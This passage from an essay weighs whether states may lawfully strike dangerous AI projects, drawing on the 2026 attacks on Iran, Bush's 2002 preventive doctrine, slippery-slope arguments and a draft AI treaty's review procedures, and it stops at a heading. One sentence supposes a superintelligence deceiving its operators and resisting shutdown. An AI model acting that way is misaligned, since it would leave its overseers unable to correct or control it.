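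On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons, collected in Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). The US ambassador to the UN treated 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. President Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first. The US government's fuller legal case of 21 April, republished as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2026), described the operation as the latest round of an ongoing conflict in which the United States was defending Israel and itself.

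Most governments took no definite side. At the Council's emergency meeting, four of the fifteen members (China, Colombia, Pakistan and Russia) objected to the attack, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, and only the United States defended it. Most of the others criticised Iran or appealed for restraint. Shany and Cohen found a similar spread outside the Council:

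| Position on the 2026 attack | Who took it | What they emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Outright support | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania | For Canada and Australia, stopping an Iranian nuclear weapon |
| Support for the aims, no verdict on legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand | Iran's conduct |
| Not in line with the law, but justified | Belgium's foreign minister | Global security |
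| Criticism on legal grounds | Spain, Italy, France | International law, though France blamed Iran for the wider escalation |
| Outright condemnation | China, Russia | The ban on force, and the talks under way when the attack began |
| Condemnation of both sides | African Union | The attack and Iran's reaction to it |

Governments were much more willing to condemn Iran's retaliation. Iran fired on its Gulf neighbours, several of which host American bases, and on 11 March the Security Council demanded that it stop. The resolution had 135 sponsors, according to Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026). It passed with 13 votes in favour, while China and Russia abstained because it ignored the American and Israeli attack, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited Article 2 and condemned both the original attack and Iran's response,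 according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026).

In 1981, by contrast, the Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, with the United States voting in favor. The lack of a resolution condemning the American bombing is only weak evidence that states have since come to accept attacks on nuclear sites, because the United States could have vetoed one and many other members had reason to fear Washington.

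Shany and Cohen think fear explains only part of the reaction. They see a wide gap between international lawyers, most of whom called the attack unlawful, and governments that excused it. One possible explanation is that governments considered the war "illegal but legitimate", a phrase that dates from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Another is the return of a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which put a state's survival before its legal duties. Shany and Cohen consider that right dangerously easy to abuse, but they also blame the Council for leaving Israel to face the Iranian threat alone.

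In a reply, Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), other lawyers deny that any new rule is emerging. They write that a state can help to change customary law by breaking it, but only if it proposes a rule that would apply to every state. Israel and the United States proposed no such rule, and the lawyers doubt that even the war's supporters would accept self-preservation as a standard that others could use against them. To change the law, governments that endorsed strikes on AI projects would also have to propose a rule that other states could use against them.

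The reply is persuasive that the law has not gained a new exception. States praised a goal or kept quiet, and hardly any adopted a legal argument that an AI power could borrow. But some of their statements were still bad for the ban. Germany's chancellor said that classifying the attack under international law would have little effect. The Dutch foreign minister said that the law was not the only framework that applied. Trump had said publicly that he did not need international law. These remarks come closer to doubting the rule than to arguing about how it applies, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's work suggests that doubting a rule damages it more.

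Governments also weaken the ban when they protest only some violations. Opinio Juris' *Active, Articulated Silence* (2026) accuses the European Union of blaming Iran while avoiding any judgement of the attack on Iran. If governments invoke the ban only against their adversaries, it will do little to protect a laboratory whose owner has few allies.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones attacked three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) says these were probably the first direct military attacks on one of the big American cloud companies. The attacks disrupted banks, payment services and food-delivery apps. On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran.

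Iran said it struck the sites because they supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. That justification falls under the law of armed conflict, which governs what each side may attack once a war has begun. Under that law, a data centre can lose its protection if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers found no public evidence that the Amazon sites met this test, and they consider the attacks likely war crimes. Buzatu (*Bombing Clouds*, 2026) adds that an attacker must check what a site is doing before firing on it.

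Iran did not claim that Amazon was training a dangerous model, so no government had to accept or reject that reason, and the attacks are not a precedent for a rule permitting strikes on dangerous AI projects. They do show that states at war are willing to bomb commercial computing sites. The Council's demand of 11 March covered every Iranian attack on Bahrain and the Emirates, so its 135 sponsors were also defending the ban on force for countries that host American servers. The sponsors might have been less bold if the attacker had been China or the United States.

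The American argument about an ongoing conflict could matter more for AI than the drones did. If past hostilities mean that a conflict is legally still under way, a government need not show that a new attack is imminent before it strikes, although it must still show that the strike is necessary and proportionate. Washington and Beijing are not at war, but each accuses the other of persistent hacking. A government lawyer who had to justify bombing an AI laboratory might find it easier to call the hacking an ongoing conflict than to defend a new exception for AI.

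### One exception for human extinction

A defender of strikes can answer that an honest exception would do less damage than such excuses. States would announce in advance that the ban protects everything except an AI project likely to destroy humanity. The exception would cover perhaps a handful of sites at any time. The reasons offered over Iran apply much more widely. ANU Reporter points out that many countries could build nuclear weapons but show no intention of using them. Many countries have also been on bad terms with another state for 47 years.

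The AI exception would have fewer targets, but more states could use it. Israel could say that Iran had threatened it in particular, and the United States needed an Israeli request before it could claim to be defending its ally. Human extinction would threaten all 193 UN members, so each could claim self-defence. They also would not have to show hostile intent, which Israel and the United States tried to establish by citing decades of Iranian threats.

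The exception would also be hard to keep narrow, because few people would demand certainty before acting to prevent extinction. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. A government that would strike at one in a hundred would struggle to explain why it should ignore one in a thousand, and nobody can measure the danger well enough to tell the two apart. Tying the exception to a compute limit instead would make it easier to police, but it would also permit strikes on many training runs that pose no threat of extinction.

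The defender also argues that if a law requires an absurd result in the gravest case, states may respect it less in ordinary ones. If officials believed that obeying the Charter meant the end of the human race, they would break it, and few people would blame them. The International Court of Justice faced a similar difficulty in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

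The Charter lets states use force to avert extinction if the Security Council authorises it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* adds that the General Assembly could plausibly support such action when a veto blocks the Council, though that reading is controversial. The defender can point out that the United States and China could each veto action against their own laboratories. The Council's approval would therefore be almost impossible to get for the projects that worry people most, and governments that believed the danger was real would have little patience with the procedure.

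States could break the ban on force in an emergency without rewriting it. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison, but necessity did not become a defence to murder. Many governments treated the Kosovo war in much the same way. Franck came to favour this kind of leniency in *Recourse to Force* (2002), more than thirty years after he had declared the ban dead.

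A government that had prevented extinction could reasonably hope for similar treatment. It would have to publish its evidence afterwards and take the blame if the evidence was poor, which ought to discourage strikes based on weak evidence. But it would depend on other states' mercy, because the International Law Commission's rules do not allow a plea of necessity for breaches of the most fundamental norms, including the ban on aggression.

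Leniency after a strike also can't replace permission announced beforehand. Yudkowsky's alliance and MAIM both depend on warning rivals, and Article 2(4) forbids threatening unlawful force as well as using it. Governments that wanted to keep the ban intact would have to stop openly threatening to bomb, which would lose them much of the deterrence that supporters of strikes hope for.

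## Would the permission spread beyond AI?

When a government announces a right to strike dangerous AI projects, others can reuse its argument. Some might adopt preventive doctrines against whichever enemies they fear. Others might apply the reasoning to other fields, such as research on deadly viruses. The reasoning can spread even if no other government chooses to imitate the doctrine, because a state that accepts the argument about AI may already have committed itself to the same conclusion about viruses.

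### The American doctrine of 2002

On 20 September 2002 President George W. Bush published a National Security Strategy in which he claimed a right to strike early. In his covering letter, quoted in Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, he promised that America would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

The White House set out its reasoning in the strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such as an army preparing to march. But terrorists and rogue states could hide chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them without warning, so the administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to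 the time and place". That argument does not depend on the kind of weapon. The administration also wrote that nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but gave no test for recognising a pretext.

Bush's officials spoke of pre-emption, but as Silverstone (2009) notes in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, they wanted to attack so-called rogue states that they merely suspected of pursuing weapons of mass destruction, which is preventive force. The United States had used such force before the doctrine existed. In *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, Steinberg (2005), who was President Clinton's deputy national security adviser from 1996 to 2000, regards the formal doctrine as a departure but not the use of preventive force. In August 1998 Clinton ordered a cruise missile attack on the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, which his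 officials linked to nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and many outside experts doubted that it had ever made anything else.

### What other governments claimed

Within about two years, officials in at least five other countries had claimed something similar:

| Country | Date | Claim | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 2002 | Prime Minister John Howard would act against terrorists abroad if he had no alternative | An attack he believed was coming |
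| North Korea | February 2003 | A foreign ministry official denied that only the United States had a right to pre-emptive attack | An American attack after the one on Iraq |
| India | April 2003 | Foreign Minister Yashwant Sinha said India had a better case against Pakistan than Washington had against Iraq | Militants crossing from Pakistan |
| Iran | August 2004 | Defence Minister Ali Shamkhani said some commanders denied that Americans had a monopoly on preventive operations | An attack on Iran's nuclear sites |
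| Russia | December 2004 | The air force commander, Vladimir Mikhailov, said his bombers could strike terrorists abroad | Groups like those that had already attacked Russia |

These governments borrowed the American vocabulary, but they mostly used it for retaliation or for pre-emption in the narrow sense, rather than to claim a right to act against distant threats, as Bush's doctrine did. Howard was talking about an attack he could stop no other way. Mikhailov spoke three months after terrorists seized a school in Beslan, where more than 330 people died. The North Koreans and Iranians were answering threats against themselves.

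Russia looks most like an imitator. Payne (2004), in *Internationally Sanctioned Preventive War?*, cites a report that the news agency ITAR-Tass attributed Russia's interest in preventive strikes to "Washington's regular employment of this method". But on 11 September 2002, nine days before Bush published his National Security Strategy, Vladimir Putin threatened to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia. Bush had previewed the idea in a speech that June, so Putin may still have learned from him. Putin may equally have wanted to attack the Chechens anyway and noticed that Washington would find it awkward to object.

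The law of the sea provides a clearer example of imitation. In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the seabed off the American coast, but left the waters above it open to everyone. Within two years Chile and Peru, citing Truman, had claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, including the fish. Washington objected for decades, but the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state economic rights out to that distance. Chile and Peru already wanted the fish, and Truman gave them an argument they had lacked. A government that already wants to wreck a rival's AI project could use a strike permission in the same way.

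### Whether the norm has spread

In political science, a "norm cascade" is the stage at which states adopt a norm largely because other states have. It seldom begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, although especially important states can count for more than others. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2014), which discusses drones and the war on terror, Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos regard preventive self-defence as a cascading norm.

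Similar conduct by other governments doesn't by itself prove that the American doctrine influenced them. Governments that face terrorists abroad and can buy cheap drones would probably use the drones whatever Washington had said. Ideally, a researcher would compare them with governments that had never heard of the doctrine, but there are none. A third of the UN's members is about 64 states, many more than had openly claimed a preventive right by the end of 2004.

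Support for changing the rules extended beyond the imitators. In *The emerging consensus for preventive war*, Dombrowski and Payne (2006) found that many states and international organisations seemed willing to allow preventive force against terrorists or their sponsors when a surprise attack could be calamitous. They still disagreed about who should decide. In December 2004, a UN panel accepted that the Security Council could authorise preventive force, but it rejected unilateral action because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". At their 2005 summit, UN members declared the existing Charter sufficient.

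Analysts also disagreed about how the disaster in Iraq would affect the doctrine. *The Future of Preemption* (The American Interest, 2005) predicted that the invasion might be the last of its kind, because the missing weapons and the violence afterwards had made a consensus for another preventive war close to impossible. Ramos argues almost the reverse, according to Mendes's review of her book, *Changing Norms Through Actions*. She thinks that the more an intervention costs, the more it reinforces the idea that a state's sovereignty depends on its behaviour. She attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can reduce by emphasising one value and playing down the other.

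For a decade the prediction of retreat looked more accurate. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, set out a much narrower right of self-defence. Bush's lawyers had wanted to allow a first strike even when the probability of a future attack was "relatively low", according to an analysis on Just Security. Then the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, without the consensus that The American Interest had thought necessary and without reviving Bush's doctrine as its legal case. So a government can abandon a preventive doctrine and later fight a war that the doctrine would have allowed.

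### Russia's case for invading Ukraine

On 24 February 2022 Putin announced what he called a special military operation in Ukraine. According to Interfax's *Putin announces special military operation over situation in Donbas*, he said that he was acting under Article 51 and that two "people's republics" in the Donbas had asked for help. Russia had recognised them as states only three days earlier. In the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative* (2022), its ambassador submitted the speech to the UN as notice of self-defence.

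Much of the speech was about a future danger. Putin said that NATO was arming Ukraine and that a clash with Russia was only a matter of time. In May he called the invasion a pre-emptive rebuff. In the earlier speech he also listed Western uses of force. In the translation The Spectator published, he condemned the bombing of Belgrade for lacking the Security Council's approval, then turned to Iraq, Libya and Syria.

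This list could not make Putin's own war lawful, because if the attack on Iraq was a crime, it gave nobody a right to attack Ukraine. He used the list to accuse his critics of hypocrisy, not as a precedent. He had relied on one earlier, in March 2014, when he cited Kosovo's independence to justify annexing Crimea.

Putin would very likely have invaded Ukraine without the precedent of the Iraq war. He had already massed well over 100,000 troops on the border, and his claims about Ukrainian history and NATO gave him enough of a pretext. But an extra pretext can still be useful if it makes other governments less willing to punish the attacker. Citing Iraq persuaded few governments, since the General Assembly condemned the invasion on 2 March 2022 by 141 votes to 5. Another 35 members abstained, for reasons including trade with Russia and resentment of the West.

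The same vocabulary appeals less to people when they are the targets. Naderi's *Weapons of Legal Justification* (2026), an article in an Iranian law journal, calls pre-emptive self-defence a pretext for Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Shamkhani had spoken more favourably of preventive operations when he expected Iranians to carry them out.

### The permission without the word "AI"

If advocates of strikes appeal to the risk of a global catastrophe, they can state their rule without mentioning AI:

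*For any two states x and y, x may strike a research programme in y if it could cause a global catastrophe.*

The general rule also seems to cover research on dangerous pathogens. In 2011 scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. But pathogens can escape, as anthrax did in 1979 from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. A flu virus as severe as H5N1 that could spread between people could kill many millions. Under the general rule, a state such as China could have bombed the laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin.

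Few people would accept that, and an air raid could release the virus it was meant to destroy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the World Health Organization advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens in its laboratories in case the fighting let them escape. Meanwhile, Russia accused those laboratories of developing weapons with American help. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no such programme. If the permission had covered research that risks catastrophe, Russia could have accused the laboratories of that too, and inspectors could not have settled the claim quickly during a war.

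Solar geoengineering fits the rule less well. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, which might also disrupt the rains that farmers in other countries depend on. Small experiments would not have these effects, and a programme large enough to change the climate would need aircraft flying for years. If it stopped, most of the particles would fall out within a year or two. Other states would therefore have time to object before force became the only remedy. Abruptly stopping a long programme could be dangerous, though, because the warming it had masked would return quickly.

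Yudkowsky cited the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in support of strikes on AI, so he has already extended the reasoning from nuclear reactors to computers. If states applied the general rule literally to nuclear weapons, they would worry most about the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's warheads. In practice, states have attacked weaker countries that might acquire a bomb, and Kissinger explicitly excluded established nuclear powers from preventive force.

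### From data centres to chip plants

The Global Times editorial on the CNAS report extends the worry to the supply chain, listing chip plants, power grids and communications hubs among the facilities that a government might label a strategic threat. Someone who permits strikes on data centres need not permit strikes on all of these. Police may shoot a gunman who is about to kill, but not the workers who made his gun. A power grid also keeps hospitals running, so an attack on it would be much harder to call proportionate.

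Military planners would still have reasons to target earlier stages of the supply chain, since in the 2026 simulation attacks on chip factories could cause much longer delays than attacks on existing computing power. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists constraints on AI that include chip factories, lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) and electricity. It also lists elite engineers and data scientists, and puts their number in the hundreds.

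Many of these targets are in countries that may have no frontier AI project. Taiwan, for example, has chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. A state that feared an American laboratory might do the laboratory more lasting damage by bombing a factory in Taiwan than by bombing a site in Texas. The strike permission does not allow this, because it covers only state *y*'s AI project, not a factory in state *z*. An advocate can argue that this limit is not arbitrary, because the factory's owners are not creating the danger and mostly serve other customers.

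Attacks on nuclear programmes have extended from buildings to people. Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, some of them in their homes. Two days after the attacks began, an Iranian missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre, and many Israelis took it as revenge for the scientists. AI researchers could become targets too, because destroying a project's computers will not remove the danger if it comes from what the researchers know.

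### Two kinds of slippery slope

Critics who call the permission a slippery slope may be making a logical claim, that a state which accepts strikes on AI has no principled reason to refuse strikes on virus laboratories or power stations. Or they may be predicting that governments will go on to strike those targets whether or not they have a good reason to stop.

In *Which Slopes Are Slippery?* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called a distinction reasonable if there is a decent argument for it, and effective if people will keep to it. A distinction can be one without being the other. The line between an AI project and a power grid is reasonable, but a frightened general may ignore it. A compute limit of 10^24 FLOP is somewhat arbitrary, since 1.1 × 10^24 is hardly more dangerous, but governments might keep to it because the figure is clear to all of them. So a critic cannot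 prove that the permission would spread just by showing that the dangers differ only by degree.

The logical version of the slippery slope argument is strongest when the reason for the permission is as broad as advocates sometimes make it. If states may strike because foreign research could cause a global catastrophe, the same reason plainly covers some virus research. Advocates can accept this, and doing so isn't always absurd. If a foreign laboratory were about to release a virus that would kill everyone, many people would want somebody to destroy the laboratory. The spread of the permission is an objection only if it leads to bad results, which here would be attacks on ordinary laboratories that carry a small or exaggerated risk.

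The causal version is plausible only if a critic can explain why one strike would lead to another. The American law professor Eugene Volokh described several possible mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One is that a first step can make the next one cheaper. Agencies that had built the malware and mapped the targets for attacks on data centres could then attack chip plants at little extra cost. Another is that people often take the law as evidence of what is right, so a public used to lawful strikes on data centres might object less to strikes on biology laboratories.

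A long chain of such steps is still improbable unless each step makes the next much more likely. If a permission for AI had a 50% chance of leading to strikes on chip plants, and each of three further extensions had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of reaching the last would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. The critic should also count only the attacks that the permission would add, because governments have bombed reactors and killed nuclear scientists without any rule about AI.

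The history of strikes on nuclear facilities offers evidence for both sides. In the more than four decades between Osirak and the American raids on Iran, no state made a habit of bombing foreign virus laboratories. But governments have mostly been restrained by the target's ability to retaliate rather than by principle, and a biology laboratory in a small country with few allies would not have that protection.

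### Whether superintelligence is different

Advocates of strikes can reply that superintelligence differs in kind from every other technology, so the permission need not extend to anything else. The pathogen case is a good test of this claim because, among other dangers that might escape from research, an engineered pandemic is the most comparable to AI.

One claimed difference is the scale of the harm. A superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas a virus would probably leave survivors in remote places. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. By these rough personal estimates, the two risks are similar in size.

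The average danger at each site may differ more. Suppose that all of Ord's AI risk came from ten projects and all of his pandemic risk from the 51 maximum-containment laboratories that researchers counted worldwide in 2023. The average risk would be 1% for an AI project and about 0.07% for a laboratory, or roughly 15 times lower. The laboratory figure might be lower still, since much of the pandemic risk would come from terrorists or secret weapons programmes. This is a fair reason to treat AI projects differently, but it depends on the numbers. A laboratory making a single exceptionally lethal virus could be more dangerous than most AI projects.

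A superintelligence could also form plans, deceive its operators and resist attempts to switch it off, while a virus has no intentions. This seems to be a difference in kind. Advocates say governments must therefore act early, before the system can defend itself, but the same argument applies to an airborne virus, which nobody can recall once it has spread through a few large cities. People would still have a better chance against the virus, because they can isolate themselves and develop vaccines, while nobody knows of a comparable remedy for a hostile superintelligence.

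The physical differences may matter more in practice. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a small team can alter a virus in an ordinary-looking building. An attacker can also bomb a data centre without releasing anything, which is not true of a virus laboratory. A state that expected only strikes on AI projects to work safely could therefore permit those and forbid strikes on virus laboratories, without claiming that AI was uniquely dangerous. The state would have to reconsider if somebody invented a safe way to sabotage a virus laboratory, perhaps by cyberattack, or if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers.

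Control of a superintelligence might also give one state power over all the others. A contagious virus would be much less useful for this because it would infect the citizens of the country that made it. But advocates who rely on this difference have changed their reason from fear of an accident to fear of domination. Other technologies could also give one state that kind of power. A nearly perfect missile shield, for example, would let its owner threaten a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Washington and Moscow worried about such shields and agreed to limit them by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, three months before Bush published his strategy.

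## Could an institution make the rule acceptable to every state?

Locke's remedy for biased judges was a common judge with authority over both sides. The authorised version of the strike permission applies this remedy by barring any state from striking until a common body has found the project dangerous. The UN Security Council could already act as that body. Most authorities think it may authorise force against a threat that is not yet imminent, so a government that wanted to strike lawfully would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.

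### The UN panel of 2004

After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's approval, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel to review how states should respond to new threats. The panel's report, *A more secure world* (2004), accepts that a state may act alone against an imminent attack. If the threat is further off, the state should take its evidence to the Council. If the Council refuses to authorize force, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and the Council can consider force again later.

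Some governments would find it too slow to wait for the UN Security Council to authorise force. The UN's High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change answered that allowing one state to act alone would allow all states to do so, which it thought too risky in a world with many perceived threats. The panel proposed no change to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and gave the Council five things to consider before authorising force: the seriousness of the threat, the purpose of the action, the alternatives, proportionality, and whether acting would probably do less harm than waiting.

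The panel's reasoning about time fits AI badly, because the last good chance to stop a project may pass long before any harm is imminent. A strike on the data centre is useless once the developer has copied the finished model to a dozen countries, even if the model then does no harm for a year. This difficulty undermines the panel's reassurance that little is lost by a refusal, but not its argument against unilateral action.

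### Evidence beforehand and penalties afterwards

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to make governments answer for these decisions. They start from the human rights of everyone affected, whatever their nationality, and conclude that preventive war is justifiable only within an institution that protects weak countries from unjustified attack without making action impossible. Banta (2018), a critic of such schemes, ranks theirs among the most sophisticated. It has five steps:

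1. A state that wants to use preventive force first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states, which commits it to the rest of the procedure.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council.
3. If the Council agrees, the state acts. An impartial body then investigates whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate.
4. Penalties follow from the findings. They fall on the attacker if it was wrong, and on the states that opposed action if they were.
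5. If the Council blocks the request, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after.

Under Article 51, by contrast, a state that uses force reports on itself, and a bad report has no stated consequences.

Buchanan and Keohane expected powerful states to try to avoid the penalties. A government might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggest that it place assets in escrow beforehand. The agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis in 1981 required this. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto the investigators' findings. The UN Charter doesn't allow vetoes on procedural questions, so the Council could decide in advance to treat the findings and penalties as procedural. Governments would also have a financial reason to cooperate. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf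 War, which the Council had authorised. The United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the later war in Iraq, which began without the Council's authorisation.

The penalties would make a government more careful, but only up to a point. Let *B* be what a state gains by destroying a dangerous project, *F* the penalty for destroying a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the project is dangerous. Leaving other costs aside, the state gains by striking when

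*p* > *F*/(*B* + *F*).

With invented figures of 100 for *B* and 25 for *F*, the government strikes if *p* is above 20%. A penalty of 100 raises the threshold to 50%. If the government thinks the project could end civilisation and puts *B* at 10,000, the same penalty deters it only when *p* is below about 1%. Fines therefore deter strikes based on ordinary suspicions much better than strikes based on fears of extinction. Penalties on states that opposed a strike also fail if the project ends civilisation, because nobody would be left to collect them.

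The investigators would also find an AI project harder to judge than a weapons programme. Investigators in Iraq could search for the missing weapons. After a successful strike on a data centre, investigators might find only burnt chips and no model. They would then have to decide whether the attacker's fear had been reasonable, given what the attacker knew.

The coalition of democracies raises a problem of consistency. China could not belong to it, so the United States and its allies could authorise an attack on a Chinese laboratory despite China's veto. The United States would have to consider whether it would accept the same power for the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China and Russia. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". The veto stops the Council from acting when the great powers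 disagree so sharply that action could lead to war between them. The coalition would bypass this safeguard in the cases that involve the two leading AI powers.

In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane considered supplementing the Council with commitments that states make in advance. For AI, this could mean that states consent beforehand to action against their own laboratories, though such consent would cover only the states that gave it.

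### An objection that no procedure can meet

Steven Lee's *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) argues that the scheme leaves out the most important requirement for justifying a preventive attack, which is to show that the target is morally liable to it. This means that the target has done something that makes the attack no wrong to it. A state that is merely expected to commit aggression has not yet done anything of that kind. Lee adds that force is seldom a last resort before the aggression has begun. He concedes that the reviewing body might one day become a real court, but too late to give legal cover to governments that want to act now.

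Buchanan and Keohane replied in the same issue with a three-page note, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005). Their original article points towards one answer by citing the criminal law of conspiracy and other incomplete crimes. Police may arrest people who have agreed to rob a bank and bought the guns, even though they have not robbed anyone.

Unlike conspirators, who intend their crime, few AI developers intend a catastrophe, so reckless endangerment is a closer comparison. Someone who speeds through a crowded street commits an offence even if he hits nobody, because he puts people at risk. A laboratory that trains a system it cannot control might be liable in the same way. Lee's view leaves some room for this. He thinks a person may resist an attacker who causes harm without being to blame, though he notes that other philosophers disagree.

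This answer works only if the risk is real. If the alarm is false, the engineers have endangered nobody, and even an impartial council's vote cannot make them morally liable to attack. A good procedure would make such deaths rarer, but they would still be unjust.

Lee also considers an exception for what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, in which extreme danger overrides the ordinary rules of war. He replies that the threat from weapons of mass destruction falls far below Walzer's threshold. Human extinction, however, would be well above it. Lee also replies that Walzer's exception covers how a state may fight, not whether it may start a war, and this objection still applies to AI.

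### How the draft treaty reviews an attack

Scher and colleagues cover disputes in Article XI of their agreement. A party that suspects another of a violation must notify it. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser may turn to the Executive Council or request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend an attack under Article XII. A party that thinks another has misused Article XII can complain in the same way.

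The definitions also make an accusation easier to support. If a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the agreement presumes that it is trying to build superintelligence. An attacker therefore needs credible evidence of a breach, such as an unreported training run, but not proof of intent.

These are real safeguards, but Article XII still lets a party attack first and face review later, so in practice the draft is a criterion version with a review attached, not the authorised version. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that parties would wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

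The review is a weak check on the most powerful parties. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. On a natural reading, either member can therefore block an inspection of its own sites, or a finding that its laboratories broke the rules or that its attack was unjustified.

The same is true of ending an attack. An attack must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its equipment, or when the attacker tells the coalition's technical body that the threat has abated. Letting an attacker stop early does no harm, but the third condition also lets it announce success without anyone checking that there was a threat or that it has ended. Since each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, an American or Chinese attacker could apparently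 veto a certificate requiring it to stop.

The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* also requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. Other states would then learn the result, though Article XII does not give them the power to overturn it.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention handles the conflict of interest differently. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the United States accused China under the draft agreement, that voting ban would leave nobody to decide, so a neutral ruling needs a larger council.

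### America and China as judges

Neither country shows much sign of trusting the other as a judge. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this would be very unlikely to let Beijing decide whether an American laboratory should be bombed.

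Governments that distrust each other can still accept reciprocal powers, because each can retaliate in kind if the other abuses them. Under the draft, mid-sized training runs that need approval must get it in writing from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse. If Washington blocked a harmless Chinese medical model out of spite, Beijing could block an American one. If the inspectors disagree, the run does not start, which is a fairly safe result. But disagreement over an attack does not prevent it, because the Council reaches no finding and each party remains free to act alone.

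Other countries would have less protection. A finding against a French company would need the same two signatures, but France would have no inspector whose signature it could withhold in return. The Council could also condemn France without its consent. A state outside the two might also be the victim. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Under the draft, Australia could complain, but the United States, where OpenAI is based, could block the finding.

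Scher and colleagues allow for more members and let the Council invite other parties to its debates. They argue that there will be no deal unless it satisfies the two leading AI powers, much as the great powers argued about the veto in 1945. This argument might persuade a smaller state to join, particularly if the state received security and access to AI in return. But it would be joining because it had no better offer, which is a weaker reason than believing the judges are fair.

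A larger body would be easier to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 members, and in 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. But the United States and China disagree about whether such a body should exist for AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have the central role. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global regulation of AI in front of other Asia-Pacific leaders. Even if such a body existed, both countries would still have a veto at the Security Council.

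### Which tests the authorised version passes

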